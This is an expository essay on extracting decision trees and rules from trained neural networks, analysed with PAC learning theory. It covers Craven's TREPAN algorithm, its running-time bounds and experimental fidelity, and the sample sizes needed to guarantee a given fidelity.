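# How learning theory bounds the cost of rule extraction and guides its design

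## Rule extraction treated as a learning problem

Rule extraction is the task of replacing a trained model, such as a neural network, with a decision tree or a set of if-then rules that gives nearly the same answers and that a person can read. A neural network consists of layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by numerical weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. Even in the 1990s, a typical network had hundreds or thousands of weights, and the effect of one feature could depend on the values of several others, so people could learn very little by reading the weights. Doctors who rely on a diagnostic model want to know how it reaches its decisions, and scientists may want to know what regularities a model has found in their data. Training a readable model on the same data is often good enough, but networks predict better on some problems, and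 extraction is an attempt to keep some of that advantage.

Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, traces the field to a routine that Stephen Gallant wrote for an expert system at the end of the 1980s. After about a decade of work, Craven and Shavlik (1999), in *Rule Extraction*, still thought the technology had made less of an impact than it should have. By then, Craven (1996) had analysed the task in the doctoral thesis *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, using learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data and computing time a learner needs. In that analysis, the algorithm that produces the tree or rules (the extractor) is the learner, and the trained model (the source model) is what it has to learn.

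### A small network and some trees that imitate it

Craven illustrates the task with a network that has one output unit and five Boolean features, x1 to x5, each equal to 1 (true) or 0 (false). The weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and a constant of −9 enters the sum. The network outputs 1 when

6x1 + 4x2 + 4x3 − 4x5 − 9 > 0

and outputs 0 otherwise. Three rules describe it exactly. The output is 1 if x1, x2 and x3 are all true; if x1 and x2 are true and x5 is false; or if x1 and x3 are true and x5 is false. To check the middle rule, put x1 = x2 = 1 and x5 = 0. The sum is then 6 + 4 − 9 = 1, and x3 and x4 can only leave it there or raise it, so the output is 1 whatever their values. Without the condition on x5 the sum could fall to −3 and the rule would fail.

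A decision tree represents a function as a flowchart. Each internal node holds a test, here on a single feature, and each leaf holds an answer. To classify an input, one starts at the top node (the root) and follows the branches that match the input's values until reaching a leaf. The size of a tree, written s, is its number of leaves, and its depth is the largest number of tests on any path from the root to a leaf. Each such path is also an if-then rule, so a tree with s leaves amounts to s rules, exactly one of which applies to any input.

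One tree that matches the network on every input tests x1 first and outputs 0 if it is false. Otherwise it tests x2 and then x3. If those two are equal, the tree outputs their common value; if they differ, it tests x5 and outputs the opposite of x5. This tree has seven leaves. Smaller trees have lower fidelity, which is the probability that the tree and the source model agree on an input drawn from a stated distribution. The fidelity figures below assume that all 32 possible inputs are equally likely.

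| Tree | Leaves | Depth | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 1 | 0 | 24/32 = 0.75 |
| Output 1 if x1 and x2 are true, otherwise 0 | 3 | 2 | 28/32 = 0.875 |
| The full tree, but with output 0 whenever x2 is false | 5 | 4 | 30/32 ≈ 0.94 |
| The full tree | 7 | 4 | 1 |

A high reported fidelity can mean little when a network gives the same output on most inputs. This network outputs 1 on only 8 of the 32 inputs, so the one-leaf tree, which ignores its input and always outputs 0, has a fidelity of 75 per cent.

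### Fidelity and accuracy

Accuracy is the probability that the tree's output matches the true label, for instance whether the patient really has the disease. Fidelity compares the tree with the source model, which may itself be wrong. Zhou writes the two quantities side by side. With f_R for the function that the rules compute, f_N for the network's function and h for the true labelling,

fidelity = 1 − Pr[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)]
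accuracy = 1 − Pr[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)].

Fidelity and accuracy conflict on any input where the network errs. The rules can either copy the error, which lowers accuracy, or give the true label, which lowers fidelity. Several groups had reported extracted rules that predicted new cases better than the network they came from, and pushing such rules to full fidelity would reduce their accuracy to the network's. Zhou recommends judging the rules by accuracy alone when the goal is an accurate, readable classifier and the network is only a means to it, and by fidelity alone when the goal is to understand the network itself.

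Separating fidelity from accuracy seems right, but the advice to ignore one of them goes further than necessary. The tree's accuracy can differ from the network's by at most the fidelity error ε, which is one minus fidelity, because their scores can differ only on inputs where they disagree. A tree with 95 per cent fidelity to a network that is 90 per cent accurate must be between 85 and 95 per cent accurate. Fidelity can also be measured without true labels, which helps when labels are expensive. The learning-theoretic results concern fidelity, and they treat the network's output as the truth whether or not it is correct.

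### From searching for rules to learning them

Most early extractors searched for rules that hold without exception by testing candidate conjunctions (conditions joined by "and") against the network. With n Boolean features there are 3^n candidates, since each feature can appear as true, appear as false or be absent. That is 243 for Craven's small network and about 7 × 10^23 for fifty features. Craven describes several ways of narrowing the search, each with a drawback. Saito and Nakano, in 1988, capped the number of conditions in a rule and considered only combinations that occurred in the training data. Their test could accept a rule that was too general, because the cap might exclude a condition that the rule needed. Gallant's test never accepted a false rule. It fixed the features mentioned in the rule, let the others take any allowed value, and computed the interval in which each unit's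 output must lie. However, it treated the hidden units (those between input and output) as if they varied independently, so it often missed general rules and returned needlessly specific ones.

Other extractors wrote rules for each unit separately. The sign of a weight shows which way a feature pushes a unit, so the search only has to consider either the feature or its negation. This reduces the number of candidate rules to 2^n, which is still exponential. These methods also assume that hidden units behave like on-off switches, but trained units often do not. The rule sets also tend to grow with the network, even when the larger network computes nothing more complicated.

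Craven and Shavlik (1994), in *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, proposed treating extraction "not as a search problem, but instead as a learning problem". The extractor learns from examples the network has labelled and can query the network on further inputs. They reported that this was more efficient than conventional search.

Angluin's *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988) had already given the standard definitions of the queries a learner can make. In a membership query, the learner names one input and receives its label, which in rule extraction means running the source model once. In a subset query, the learner names a region of inputs and asks whether they all belong to the target class; if not, it receives an input that does not. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete hypothesis and asks whether it matches the target everywhere;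 if not, it again receives a counterexample. For example, if the extractor proposes the three-leaf tree from the table, a possible counterexample is the input with only x1, x2 and x5 true, where the tree outputs 1 and the network, whose sum is −3, outputs 0. The learner cannot choose which counterexample it receives, so a correct algorithm has to work with any of them.

The 1994 algorithm relied on subset queries. Craven later pointed out that a subset query amounts to testing a rule, which is easy for a single-layer network but hard for a deeper one, so part of the old difficulty remained. He therefore used only membership queries in his next extractor, TREPAN, which grows a decision tree. Craven and Shavlik also presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. Membership queries take little computation and work on almost any classifier, not just neural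 networks.

### What a guarantee promises

An extractor that sees only some of the model's outputs cannot be certain that its tree is faithful. The usual standard of success allows for this. It is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, and Leslie Valiant introduced it in 1984. It has two parameters: the permitted error ε and the failure probability δ, which covers the chance that the random examples were unrepresentative. An algorithm PAC-learns a class of functions if, for every target in the class, every distribution D over the inputs and every choice of ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis h satisfying

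Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, with x drawn from D,

where f is the target. The learning is efficient if the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the number of features, the size of the target, 1/ε and 1/δ. When f is the source model's function, the error in this definition is exactly the fidelity error. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the extractor may miss 95 per cent fidelity at most once in a hundred runs.

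The PAC standard also gives a way round equivalence queries, which a source model cannot answer directly. Comparing a tree with a model on all inputs over fifty Boolean features would take about 10^15 runs of each. Angluin replaced the query with a random test. To check its i-th hypothesis, the learner draws at least

(1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

labelled inputs from D. Any disagreement serves as a counterexample, and if there is none the learner stops. A hypothesis with error above ε passes a test of q inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)^q, which for this sample size is at most δ/2^i. Adding up over all i gives a total chance of stopping on a bad hypothesis of at most δ. For ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01 the first check needs 106 inputs and the tenth needs 231.

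The definition above puts no restriction on the form of h. Proper learning requires the output to have a promised form, such as a decision tree, which can greatly increase the number of queries needed. Angluin considers a target that consists of a single unknown string of n bits. If every equivalence query must itself name one string, the learner may need 2^n − 1 queries, because each wrong guess can rule out only itself. If any set is allowed, the learner can propose the empty set, and the only possible counterexample is the hidden string. Extraction usually needs proper learning, since its purpose is to produce output in a particular form. Craven discusses an algorithm by Nader Bshouty that can learn the function of any decision tree over Boolean features from membership and equivalence queries. It outputs a three-layer circuit of AND and OR gates rather than a tree, though Craven thought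 that such circuits might be reasonably comprehensible.

### What querying makes easier, and what stays hard

In ordinary learning, labels are expensive or slow to obtain. A hospital has a limited number of diagnosed patients, and Angluin doubted that a learning program could easily produce artificial X-rays for an expert to label. In rule extraction, however, the source model can label any input of the right format with one evaluation.

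The extractor's freedom to choose the inputs matters most near the bottom of a tree. An ordinary tree learner divides its data at every test, so 1,000 examples spread evenly over a tree of depth five leave about 31 at each leaf, and the learner must choose the lowest tests and the answers from very few examples. An extractor can generate more inputs that satisfy the conditions on the path to a node and have the model label them, so it can make its choice there from as large a sample as at the root.

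None of this shows which inputs matter. The PAC guarantee holds for the distribution that supplied the examples, and the extractor usually has only a finite set of real inputs. Craven notes that these inputs need no true labels, and that unlabelled data is often plentiful. When it is scarce, the extractor has to estimate the distribution and sample from that estimate, and the guarantee then covers the estimate rather than the real distribution. The tree's fidelity can differ greatly between the two, even on Craven's five-feature network. Suppose that in real data x1 is always true, x2 is true half the time, x5 always equals x2, and x3 is always the opposite of x2. The three-leaf tree then disagrees with the network on every real input. An extractor that estimated how often each feature is true, but sampled the features independently, would estimate the tree's fidelity at 75 per cent.

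The other difficulty is readability, which more queries do not solve. A tree with a leaf for every possible input has perfect fidelity but is too large to be useful. Craven measured complexity by counting internal nodes and the features mentioned in their tests, on the premise that simpler descriptions are easier to understand. These counts are a rough measure of how easy a tree is to understand, but an algorithm can control them. A source model may also have no small tree that matches it well. The sensible goal is then to find the best tree of a readable size, which is the setting of agnostic learning.

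Craven gave two reasons for studying extraction as a learning problem. He wanted to bound the computation needed to extract a hypothesis with a specified fidelity, and he wanted to use the analysis to build better extractors. As a precedent for the second, he could point to C4.5, one of the most widely used tree learners. An analysis of weak learning, in which each test need only do slightly better than chance, had led to a proposed improvement to C4.5. On the bounds, he left open which formal model of learning best suits extraction, and what minimal assumptions would allow a proof that TREPAN, or a modified version of it, learns efficiently.

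## TREPAN's running time and the fidelity of its trees

Craven bounded the time TREPAN needs to add one node to a tree and measured the fidelity of the finished trees on eight tasks. The bound follows from how TREPAN draws inputs and searches for tests.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

TREPAN takes a source model and its training examples, and replaces the examples' labels with the model's outputs. It then grows a tree from the root down, much as C4.5 does, except that it adds artificial examples at each node until the node has a minimum number (10,000 in Craven's main experiments). With that minimum, if 400 training examples reach a node, TREPAN generates another 9,600 and labels them with the source model before choosing the node's test or answer.

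To make the artificial inputs resemble real ones, TREPAN estimates the distribution of each feature from the training data. It uses the observed frequencies for discrete features, and for continuous ones it places a narrow bell curve on every observed value and averages the curves. Treating the features separately loses any dependence between them. TREPAN recovers some of that dependence by making new estimates further down the tree, from the training examples that reach a given node. Those examples may be few, so it adopts the new estimates only if they differ significantly, in a statistical test, from the ones it used higher up.

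An artificial input must also satisfy the conditions on the path to its node. This is easy when each test on the path involves one feature, because TREPAN can restrict that feature to its allowed values. However, TREPAN normally uses m-of-n tests, which are true when at least m of n listed conditions hold. These tests can make a tree much smaller. In the five-feature network of the previous section, if x1 is true, the output is 1 exactly when at least two of the conditions "x2", "x3" and "not x5" hold. A tree that tests x1 and then 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5} needs three leaves to match the network on every input, while the matching tree with single-feature tests had seven.

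To satisfy an m-of-n test, TREPAN picks conditions at random, favouring more likely ones, and imposes them until enough hold. It then draws a value for each feature. Craven states that this gives the correct distribution of inputs under the constraints, but his own worked example shows a bias. In that example, x1 is uniform between 0.4 and 1, x2 is true half the time, and the input must have x1 below 0.6 or x2 true. Both conditions should hold in 25 per cent of such inputs, but under TREPAN's procedure they hold in 40 per cent. Drawing inputs freely and discarding those that fail the test would remove the bias but would require more draws.

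TREPAN starts its search for a test with the single-feature test that has the highest information gain, or the largest reduction in uncertainty about the label. It then tries adding one condition at a time, keeping m the same or raising it by one. In the example, among inputs with x1 true, the search can go from x2 to 2-of-{x2, x3} and then to 2-of-{x2, x3, not x5}, with the gain rising from 0.19 to 0.31 to 1 bit. TREPAN keeps the two best candidates at each stage and rejects any addition that does not significantly change how the test divides the examples. It also never uses a feature in two m-of-n tests on the same path. Without that rule, finding an input that satisfies all the tests could be NP-hard, which means no polynomial-time method is known.

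Ordinary tree learners finish one branch before starting the next. TREPAN expands the most promising leaf first, scoring each leaf N by

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)).

Here reach(N) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity(N) is the estimated fraction of those on which the tree and the source model agree. The score is therefore the leaf's contribution to the tree's total fidelity error. If the root of the example tree tests x1, the leaf for x1 false always agrees with the network and scores 0. Half of all inputs reach the other leaf, where any single answer agrees with the network half the time, so it scores 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and TREPAN expands it next. A split can remove at most this much error, and the best available test may remove very little of it.

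TREPAN keeps a node as a leaf if it has seen enough inputs there and the source model gives the same output on all of them. The required number of inputs is z²(1 − ε)/ε, where ε is the tolerated share of other outputs and z is the normal-distribution cut-off for the chosen significance level. With ε and the significance level both set to 0.05, as in Craven and Shavlik's paper on TREPAN, this comes to 52 inputs. The formula uses a normal approximation, and an exact calculation gives 59.

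TREPAN also stops when the tree reaches a size set by the user. Each expansion produces a larger tree, so a run yields a sequence of trees, and TREPAN can return the one with the highest fidelity on a held-out validation set. Finally, it replaces any subtree whose leaves all predict the same class with a single leaf.

### The cost of one node

Craven's bound uses four quantities: m is the sample size at the node, counting both real and artificial inputs; n is the number of features; v is the largest number of values that any discrete feature can take, or 2 if all features are continuous; and d is the depth of the node. This m and n are unrelated to the letters in "m-of-n". The notation O(·) leaves out constant factors.

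The search for an m-of-n test takes the most time, and its cost is a product of three factors:

- A test can contain up to nv conditions, so evaluating it on m inputs takes O(mnv) steps.
- Each round of the search considers O(mn) possible additions, because a continuous feature can have a threshold between any two neighbouring values in the sample.
- The search can run for O(nv) rounds before it runs out of conditions to add.

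Multiplying these gives O(m²n³v²).

When drawing an input, TREPAN may have to impose nv conditions to satisfy one m-of-n test. Selecting each condition takes O(nv) steps and updating the feature's distribution takes O(m), so each test takes O(mnv + n²v²) steps. The path has at most d such tests and TREPAN draws m inputs, so drawing the whole sample takes O(dm²nv + dmn²v²) steps. If the tree is no deeper than the number of features, neither term exceeds the time for the search, and expanding a node takes O(m²n³v²) steps.

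Without m-of-n tests, TREPAN compares only O(mn) single-feature tests on m inputs, which takes O(m²n) steps. Drawing an input then takes O(dmn) steps, so drawing all m takes O(dm²n), which is also the bound for the whole node. Doubling the number of features doubles this bound, but multiplies the bound with m-of-n tests by eight. Both are worst-case bounds, and a search that stops after a few additions takes far less time.

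The analysis assumes that the source model takes constant time to label an input. Craven also considered a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares each input with all its stored examples. If it stores about m examples, labelling the sample takes O(m²) steps, which is still fewer than drawing the sample takes. With a very slow source model, labelling could take longer than drawing, since TREPAN may need thousands of labels at every node.

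### Why the bound does not settle fidelity

The time to build a tree with k internal nodes is at most k times the bound for one node. Craven treats k as a constant because the user sets it in advance. But a user who wants 95 per cent fidelity can't work out from the derivation how large k must be, because nothing in it depends on the function that the source model computes.

Suppose, for instance, that a model outputs 1 when an odd number of its 20 Boolean features are true, and that all inputs are equally likely. If a path leaves even one feature untested, both outputs remain equally likely at its leaf. If each node tests a single feature, a tree with 31 internal nodes therefore has a fidelity of almost exactly 50 per cent, and a perfect tree needs 2^20 leaves, about a million. Yet the bound per node is the same as for a 20-feature model that a three-leaf tree could match.

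Even when a faithful small tree exists, TREPAN may miss it because it picks each test greedily, without considering later ones. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) suggests labeling a sample with the source model's outputs and using existing solvers to search for an optimal tree under a limit such as maximum depth. That would remove the losses caused by greedy choices on the sample, but the user would still have to guess the limit.

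Craven listed the lack of a link between effort and fidelity as one of TREPAN's main limitations. Nearly three decades later, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues still knew of no practical method for extracting trees from neural networks that guaranteed the trees' fidelity (*Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, 2024).

### Fidelity in the experiments

For his main experiments, Craven chose six classification tasks on which neural networks predicted better than ordinary decision trees. He used ten-fold cross-validation on most of the data sets and four-fold on the protein-coding data. Five tasks used single networks with at most one hidden layer. The telephone-fault task used an ensemble of twenty networks with about 10,800 parameters in total. TREPAN could grow trees of up to 31 internal nodes and used a tenth of the training data to choose among the trees.

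In the table, "conditions" counts every condition in every test, so a 2-of-3 test adds three. All figures except the number of examples are averages over the test runs.

| Task | Examples | Fidelity (%) | Network accuracy (%) | TREPAN accuracy (%) | C4.5 accuracy (%) | TREPAN internal nodes | TREPAN conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 20,000 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.1 | 90.4 | 9.0 | 70.5 |
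| Heart disease | 303 | 96.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 | 74.6 | 10.7 | 24.4 |
| Stress in English words (NETtalk) | 5,438 | 91.0 | 87.2 | 83.9 | 80.9 | 26.2 | 68.8 |
| Promoters (DNA sites where gene copying starts) | 468 | 89.1 | 90.6 | 87.4 | 85.0 | 11.7 | 105.5 |
| Telephone faults | 2,686 | 89.3 | 65.3 | 63.3 | 60.7 | 9.5 | 26.3 |
| Party of US House members | 435 | 96.8 | 92.2 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 11.5 | 29.7 |

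Fidelity ranges from 89.1 to 96.8 per cent. Craven's chapter summary gives 97.7 per cent for the House members, which does not match his detailed results. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all six tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on four. These results support using extraction where networks have an advantage, but they cannot show how often networks have one because of how the tasks were chosen.

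The promoter results show that a loss of fidelity need not bring an equal loss of accuracy. The tree and the network disagreed on 10.9 per cent of inputs, yet the tree was only 3.2 percentage points less accurate. With two classes, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the network must have been the correct one on about 7 per cent of all inputs and the tree on about 4 per cent.

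Some of these trees are more complex than their node counts suggest. Craven's sample tree for protein-coding DNA has two internal nodes, but one tests whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold and the other whether at least 14 of 28 do. A biologist would probably learn little from the second test. C4.5 used 153 nodes on this task, each with a single condition, so its trees were not easy to read either.

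The earlier paper by Craven and Shavlik covered four of these tasks, using at least 1,000 inputs per test instead of 10,000 and trees with at most 15 internal nodes. Fidelity was 85.7 per cent for promoters and between 92.4 and 95.9 per cent for the others. The later figures are higher on all four tasks, by 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. Larger samples may have helped, but the methods for finding tests and modelling the inputs had also changed.

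Craven also extracted trees from two networks that other researchers had built. One predicted movements in the exchange rate between the dollar and the German mark. TREPAN had to reproduce only whether the network predicted a rise or a fall. The first test in the tree gave about 80 per cent fidelity, and adding more tests hardly improved it. The final tree had five internal nodes. Craven attributes the lack of improvement to the many network predictions that lay close to zero, where a tiny change turns a rise into a fall. Simulated trading with the tree gave profits close to those from the network, which fits this explanation, though the test period was only 216 days.

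The other network controlled lifts in a simulated ten-storey building, deciding whether a lift should stop at the next floor or continue. TREPAN worked from 16,623 decisions recorded while passengers were travelling down. Its tree had four internal nodes and agreed with the network on 89.4 per cent of decisions under the same kind of traffic. Agreement was 90.8 per cent when upward traffic was added and 91.9 per cent with twice as much upward traffic. Most disagreements occurred where the network rated stopping and continuing almost equally. Fidelity counts these disagreements as much as any others, so for both networks it probably understates how well each tree captured the decisions that mattered.

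### Which parts of TREPAN matter

In his lesion experiments, Craven removed or replaced one component of TREPAN at a time and compared fidelity on the six classification tasks as the trees grew. Growing the tree one full level at a time, instead of expanding the best leaf first, made little difference on any task. Best-first growth mainly helped by letting the user stop at any number of nodes.

Among trees with the same number of nodes, replacing m-of-n tests with single-feature tests lowered fidelity on most tasks. On promoters, a single m-of-n test did better than much larger trees without such tests. Comparing trees by node count favours m-of-n tests, because a node with twenty conditions counts the same as a node with one. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) notes that m-of-n tests also make TREPAN harder to apply to problems with many features, and describes later extractors that return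 to single-feature tests. One keeps TREPAN's sampling method but builds the tree with CART, a standard tree learner.

The way TREPAN generated inputs had a larger and less consistent effect. Re-estimating the feature distributions at lower nodes gave almost the same fidelity as estimating them once at the root. Drawing inputs uniformly gave considerably worse fidelity on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults, because TREPAN used its nodes on regions where real inputs rarely occur.

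Craven then dropped the artificial inputs, so that TREPAN learned only from training examples labelled by the network. Fidelity fell on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters, but barely changed on the House members or on protein-coding DNA, where training examples were plentiful. *NN2Rules* (2022), which presents a method for extracting rule lists, uses this reduced version as its "TREPAN" baseline. Craven's results suggest that such a baseline can understate the full algorithm's fidelity.

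On telephone faults, however, dropping the artificial inputs raised fidelity from 89.3 per cent to over 95 per cent. Craven attributes this to dependence between many of the task's features. TREPAN drew the features almost independently, so it produced combinations that real telephone lines would not show and fitted the tree to them. With only about 2,400 training examples in each run, more than three quarters of the 10,000 inputs at the root were artificial. That proportion alone cannot be the cause of the lower fidelity, because it was even higher for heart disease, where artificial inputs helped. Craven's explanation is plausible, but he did not test it by giving TREPAN a better model of the inputs. He left that to future work and suggested a Bayesian network, which represents dependencies between features explicitly.

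## How many examples a given fidelity requires

In Craven's main experiments, TREPAN used a minimum sample of 10,000 inputs at each node, a number that was not derived from a target fidelity. Learning theory has formulas for calculating the number of inputs from such a target, and the result depends on how the inputs will be used. The number needed to measure the fidelity of one finished tree does not depend on the tree's size or the number of features. Choosing a tree from all those of a given size takes more inputs, because with so many candidates, some poor ones will match the source model on a small sample by luck.

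### Checking one finished tree

To measure a tree's fidelity, one draws m fresh inputs from the distribution D, runs the tree and the source model on each, and records how often they agree. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent observations can stray from its expected value, gives

Pr[|measured fidelity − true fidelity| ≥ t] ≤ 2e^(−2mt²),

where t is the margin of error. The right-hand side is at most δ when

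m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2t²).

Estimating fidelity to within five percentage points with δ = 0.05 requires 738 inputs, and estimating it to within one point requires 18,445. The inputs must be fresh because an extractor fits its tree to the inputs it learns from, so agreement on those inputs overstates fidelity.

Many published fidelity figures come from fewer inputs than this. The heart-disease data in Craven's experiments cover 303 patients. For a single tree checked on 303 fresh patients, the inequality gives a margin of 7.8 points. That margin is pessimistic for a tree with fidelity near 96 per cent, because the inequality does not account for how rare disagreements are. The usual normal approximation gives about 2.2 points.

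If the tree and the model agree on every fresh input, far fewer inputs are enough to show high fidelity. A tree with fidelity error above ε agrees with the model on all m inputs with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. For ε = δ = 0.05, this bound falls below δ at 59 inputs, the same number the exact calculation gave for TREPAN's test of a single leaf.

### Choosing among many trees

Those 59 inputs are too few for choosing a tree. A tree with 90 per cent fidelity matches the model on all 59 with probability 0.002, so about 2,000 out of a million such trees would do so. The sample has to be large enough to make it unlikely that even one low-fidelity tree matches the model on every input.

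Let H be the set of trees that the extractor may output, and |H| their number. A particular tree with error above ε matches all m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The probability that at least one poor tree does so is no more than the sum of the individual probabilities, and H contains at most |H| poor trees. The total is therefore at most |H|e^(−εm). Requiring this to be at most δ and solving for m gives

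m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With a sample of this size, any tree in H that matches the source model on every example has fidelity of at least 1 − ε, except with probability δ.

Applying the bound requires counting the possible trees. A tree with 16 leaves has 15 internal nodes, which can be arranged in 9,694,845 ways. With 50 Boolean features, there are 50^15 ways to assign a feature to each internal node and 2^16 ways to assign answers to the leaves. The product is about 1.9 × 10^37, and its natural logarithm is 85.9. The count also covers smaller trees, because one can split a leaf and give both new leaves the same answer. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 1,778 inputs.

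The table shows how the number changes when one setting changes and the others stay the same.

| Setting | Inputs required |
|---|---|
| 50 features, 16 leaves, ε = δ = 0.05 | 1,778 |
| δ = 0.001 | 1,856 |
| 100 features | 1,986 |
| 32 leaves | 3,674 |
| ε = 0.01 | 8,886 |
| m-of-n tests instead of single-feature tests | 18,257 |

Doubling the number of features raises the number of examples required by only about 12 per cent, while doubling the number of leaves slightly more than doubles it. For a tree of the same size, m-of-n tests require more examples because 3^50 possible sets of conditions and up to 50 values of m give up to 50 × 3^50 possible tests at every node. A tree with m-of-n tests may need far fewer nodes, however, which would reduce the number of examples required.

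Continuous features allow infinitely many thresholds, so counting the trees works only if the thresholds are limited. With 1,000 possible thresholds for each of the 50 features, the extraction requires about 3,850 inputs. All these figures are upper bounds, and fewer inputs may be enough, because many different trees compute the same function and the sum of probabilities ignores the overlap between similar trees.

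The guarantee holds only if the extractor finds a tree that agrees with the source model on every example, and the bound does not limit how long this takes. If no tree in H fits all the examples, the extractor has to compare imperfect trees, and the number of examples required can grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

### Sampling in place of equivalence queries

Angluin's random test, which replaces an equivalence query with labelled draws, uses the same calculation but divides the failure probability differently. The bound for a finite class gives each tree in H an equal share, δ/|H|. Angluin's test gives δ/2^i to the i-th proposal, so δ is divided only among the hypotheses the learner proposes. Later checks need more inputs, but for the 16-leaf trees, a single check doesn't need as many as the whole-class sample until about the 124th proposal.

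But each check uses new draws, so 123 checks would take about 113,000 inputs. An extractor whose hypotheses all belong to H can avoid this by drawing one sample of 1,778 inputs and using it for every check. With probability at least 1 − δ, no poor tree in H matches that sample, regardless of the order in which the extractor proposes them. The extractor needs new draws for each check when its hypotheses lie outside H, as with the circuits that Bshouty's algorithm produces.

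Angluin describes another learner of this kind, which keeps every hypothesis that fits the counterexamples so far and proposes their majority vote. A counterexample shows that the majority was wrong on some input, so it eliminates at least half of the remaining hypotheses. For the 1.9 × 10^37 trees above, 123 equivalence queries would be enough. But each proposal could require a vote among up to that many trees, and Angluin considers a direct implementation infeasible for most problems.

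Sampling can also take far fewer draws than the number of queries it replaces. Finding Angluin's hidden string by guessing one string at a time can take about 10^15 equivalence queries for 50 bits. The PAC learner draws random strings and outputs the hidden one if it turns up. Otherwise, it outputs any string the sample has not ruled out. The finite-class bound gives 754 draws for 50 bits with ε = δ = 0.05. The learner may well output the wrong string, but only when that string and the hidden one are both too unlikely to matter for fidelity.

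### Examples for rarely reached leaves

A sample large enough for the whole tree may contain almost no examples from some of its leaves. If an input reaches a leaf with probability w, an extractor that draws from D and discards inputs that do not reach the leaf needs 1/w draws on average for each usable example. In a balanced tree with 32 equally likely leaves, collecting 10,000 examples at one leaf takes about 320,000 draws. The source model has to label only the inputs that reach the leaf, so if the supply of inputs is unlimited, the discarded draws mainly waste computing time. A fixed stock of real inputs strictly limits how many examples are available at each leaf. For example, a stock of 1,778 contains about two examples for a leaf with w = 0.001.

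TREPAN avoids most of this waste by generating inputs that already satisfy the conditions on the path. Rare leaves also matter less, because a leaf that is wrong on every input reaching it lowers fidelity by at most w. In a tree with s leaves, an extractor can therefore ignore all leaves with w below ε/(2s) and lose at most ε/2 in total. For 16 leaves and ε = 0.05, that threshold is about 0.0016, so no leaf worth refining needs more than 640 draws per example. By this reasoning, TREPAN's fixed minimum sample at every node is larger than fidelity requires at the rarest nodes.

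### Inputs from an estimated distribution

The source model can label any number of inputs but cannot supply realistic ones, and an extractor that samples from an estimate D′ instead of D has a guarantee only for D′. One can limit how far fidelity on real inputs may differ, using the total variation distance TV(D, D′), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that D and D′ assign to any set of inputs. Let A be the set of inputs on which the tree and the source model disagree. The tree's fidelity is 1 − D(A) under D and 1 − D′(A) under D′, so the two differ by

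|D(A) − D′(A)| ≤ TV(D, D′).

A tree with fidelity error ε under the estimate thus has an error of at most ε + TV(D, D′) on real inputs.

The bound can be exact. In the earlier example of dependent features in Craven's five-feature network, real inputs had only two combinations of x2, x3 and x5, each with probability 1/2. Sampling the features independently gives all eight combinations a probability of 1/8. The total variation distance is

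½ × [2 × (1/2 − 1/8) + 6 × 1/8] = 0.75,

and the three-leaf tree's fidelity fell by exactly that much, from 75 per cent under the estimate to zero on real inputs. The change is often smaller, because the tree and the model may disagree mainly where the estimate is good.

In practice, nobody knows the total variation distance. Fifty Boolean features have about 10^15 combinations, and a few thousand real inputs are far too few to estimate how likely most of them are. It is safer to choose the tree using generated inputs and keep some real inputs for checking it. The Hoeffding calculation then applies to D itself, however poor the estimate of D was. Measuring fidelity to within five points takes 738 real inputs, which don't need true labels. On Craven's telephone data, a test on real examples revealed the harm done by artificial inputs.

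### What access to the source model saves

In the finite-class bound, the source model is an unknown function that labels random inputs. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) analyses what changes when the algorithm has the model itself. Distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one, and includes rule extraction. In the paper's definition of PAC-distillation, the algorithm receives a source model f from a class F and random unlabelled inputs from an unknown distribution, and must output a model from a target class G that meets the usual PAC standard.

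His main result on sample size concerns perfect distillation, in which G can imitate every model in F to any accuracy under any distribution. If the possible inputs can be listed one after another, as all finite strings of text can, then

⌈ln(1/δ)/ε⌉

samples are enough. For ε = δ = 0.05 that is 60, whatever the sizes of F and G.

The proof uses growing finite sets of inputs X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which together contain every input. For each set X_j, some model g_j in G must agree with f on the whole set. This is because each input has probability 1/|X_j| under the uniform distribution on X_j, so a model with error below that value is correct on all of them, and perfect distillation guarantees that G contains such a model. The algorithm draws m samples, finds the smallest set X_j that contains them all and outputs g_j, which can err only outside X_j. If more than ε of the probability lies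 outside X_j, all m samples missed that region, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m ≤ δ.

The term ln|H| has disappeared because the algorithm uses the samples only to find out where real inputs lie. In the finite-class bound, random examples must reveal every poor tree, but here the algorithm can compare g_j with f on any input. Given unlimited time, membership queries would be enough for this comparison, since each X_j is finite.

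Boix-Adserà also shows that, in general, no algorithm can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor. In his example, the source model always outputs 0, and each target model outputs 1 beyond some threshold on the whole numbers. Inputs from the data distribution equal 1 with probability 1 − ε and some large number otherwise. Until that number appears in the sample, the algorithm cannot determine how high to set the threshold.

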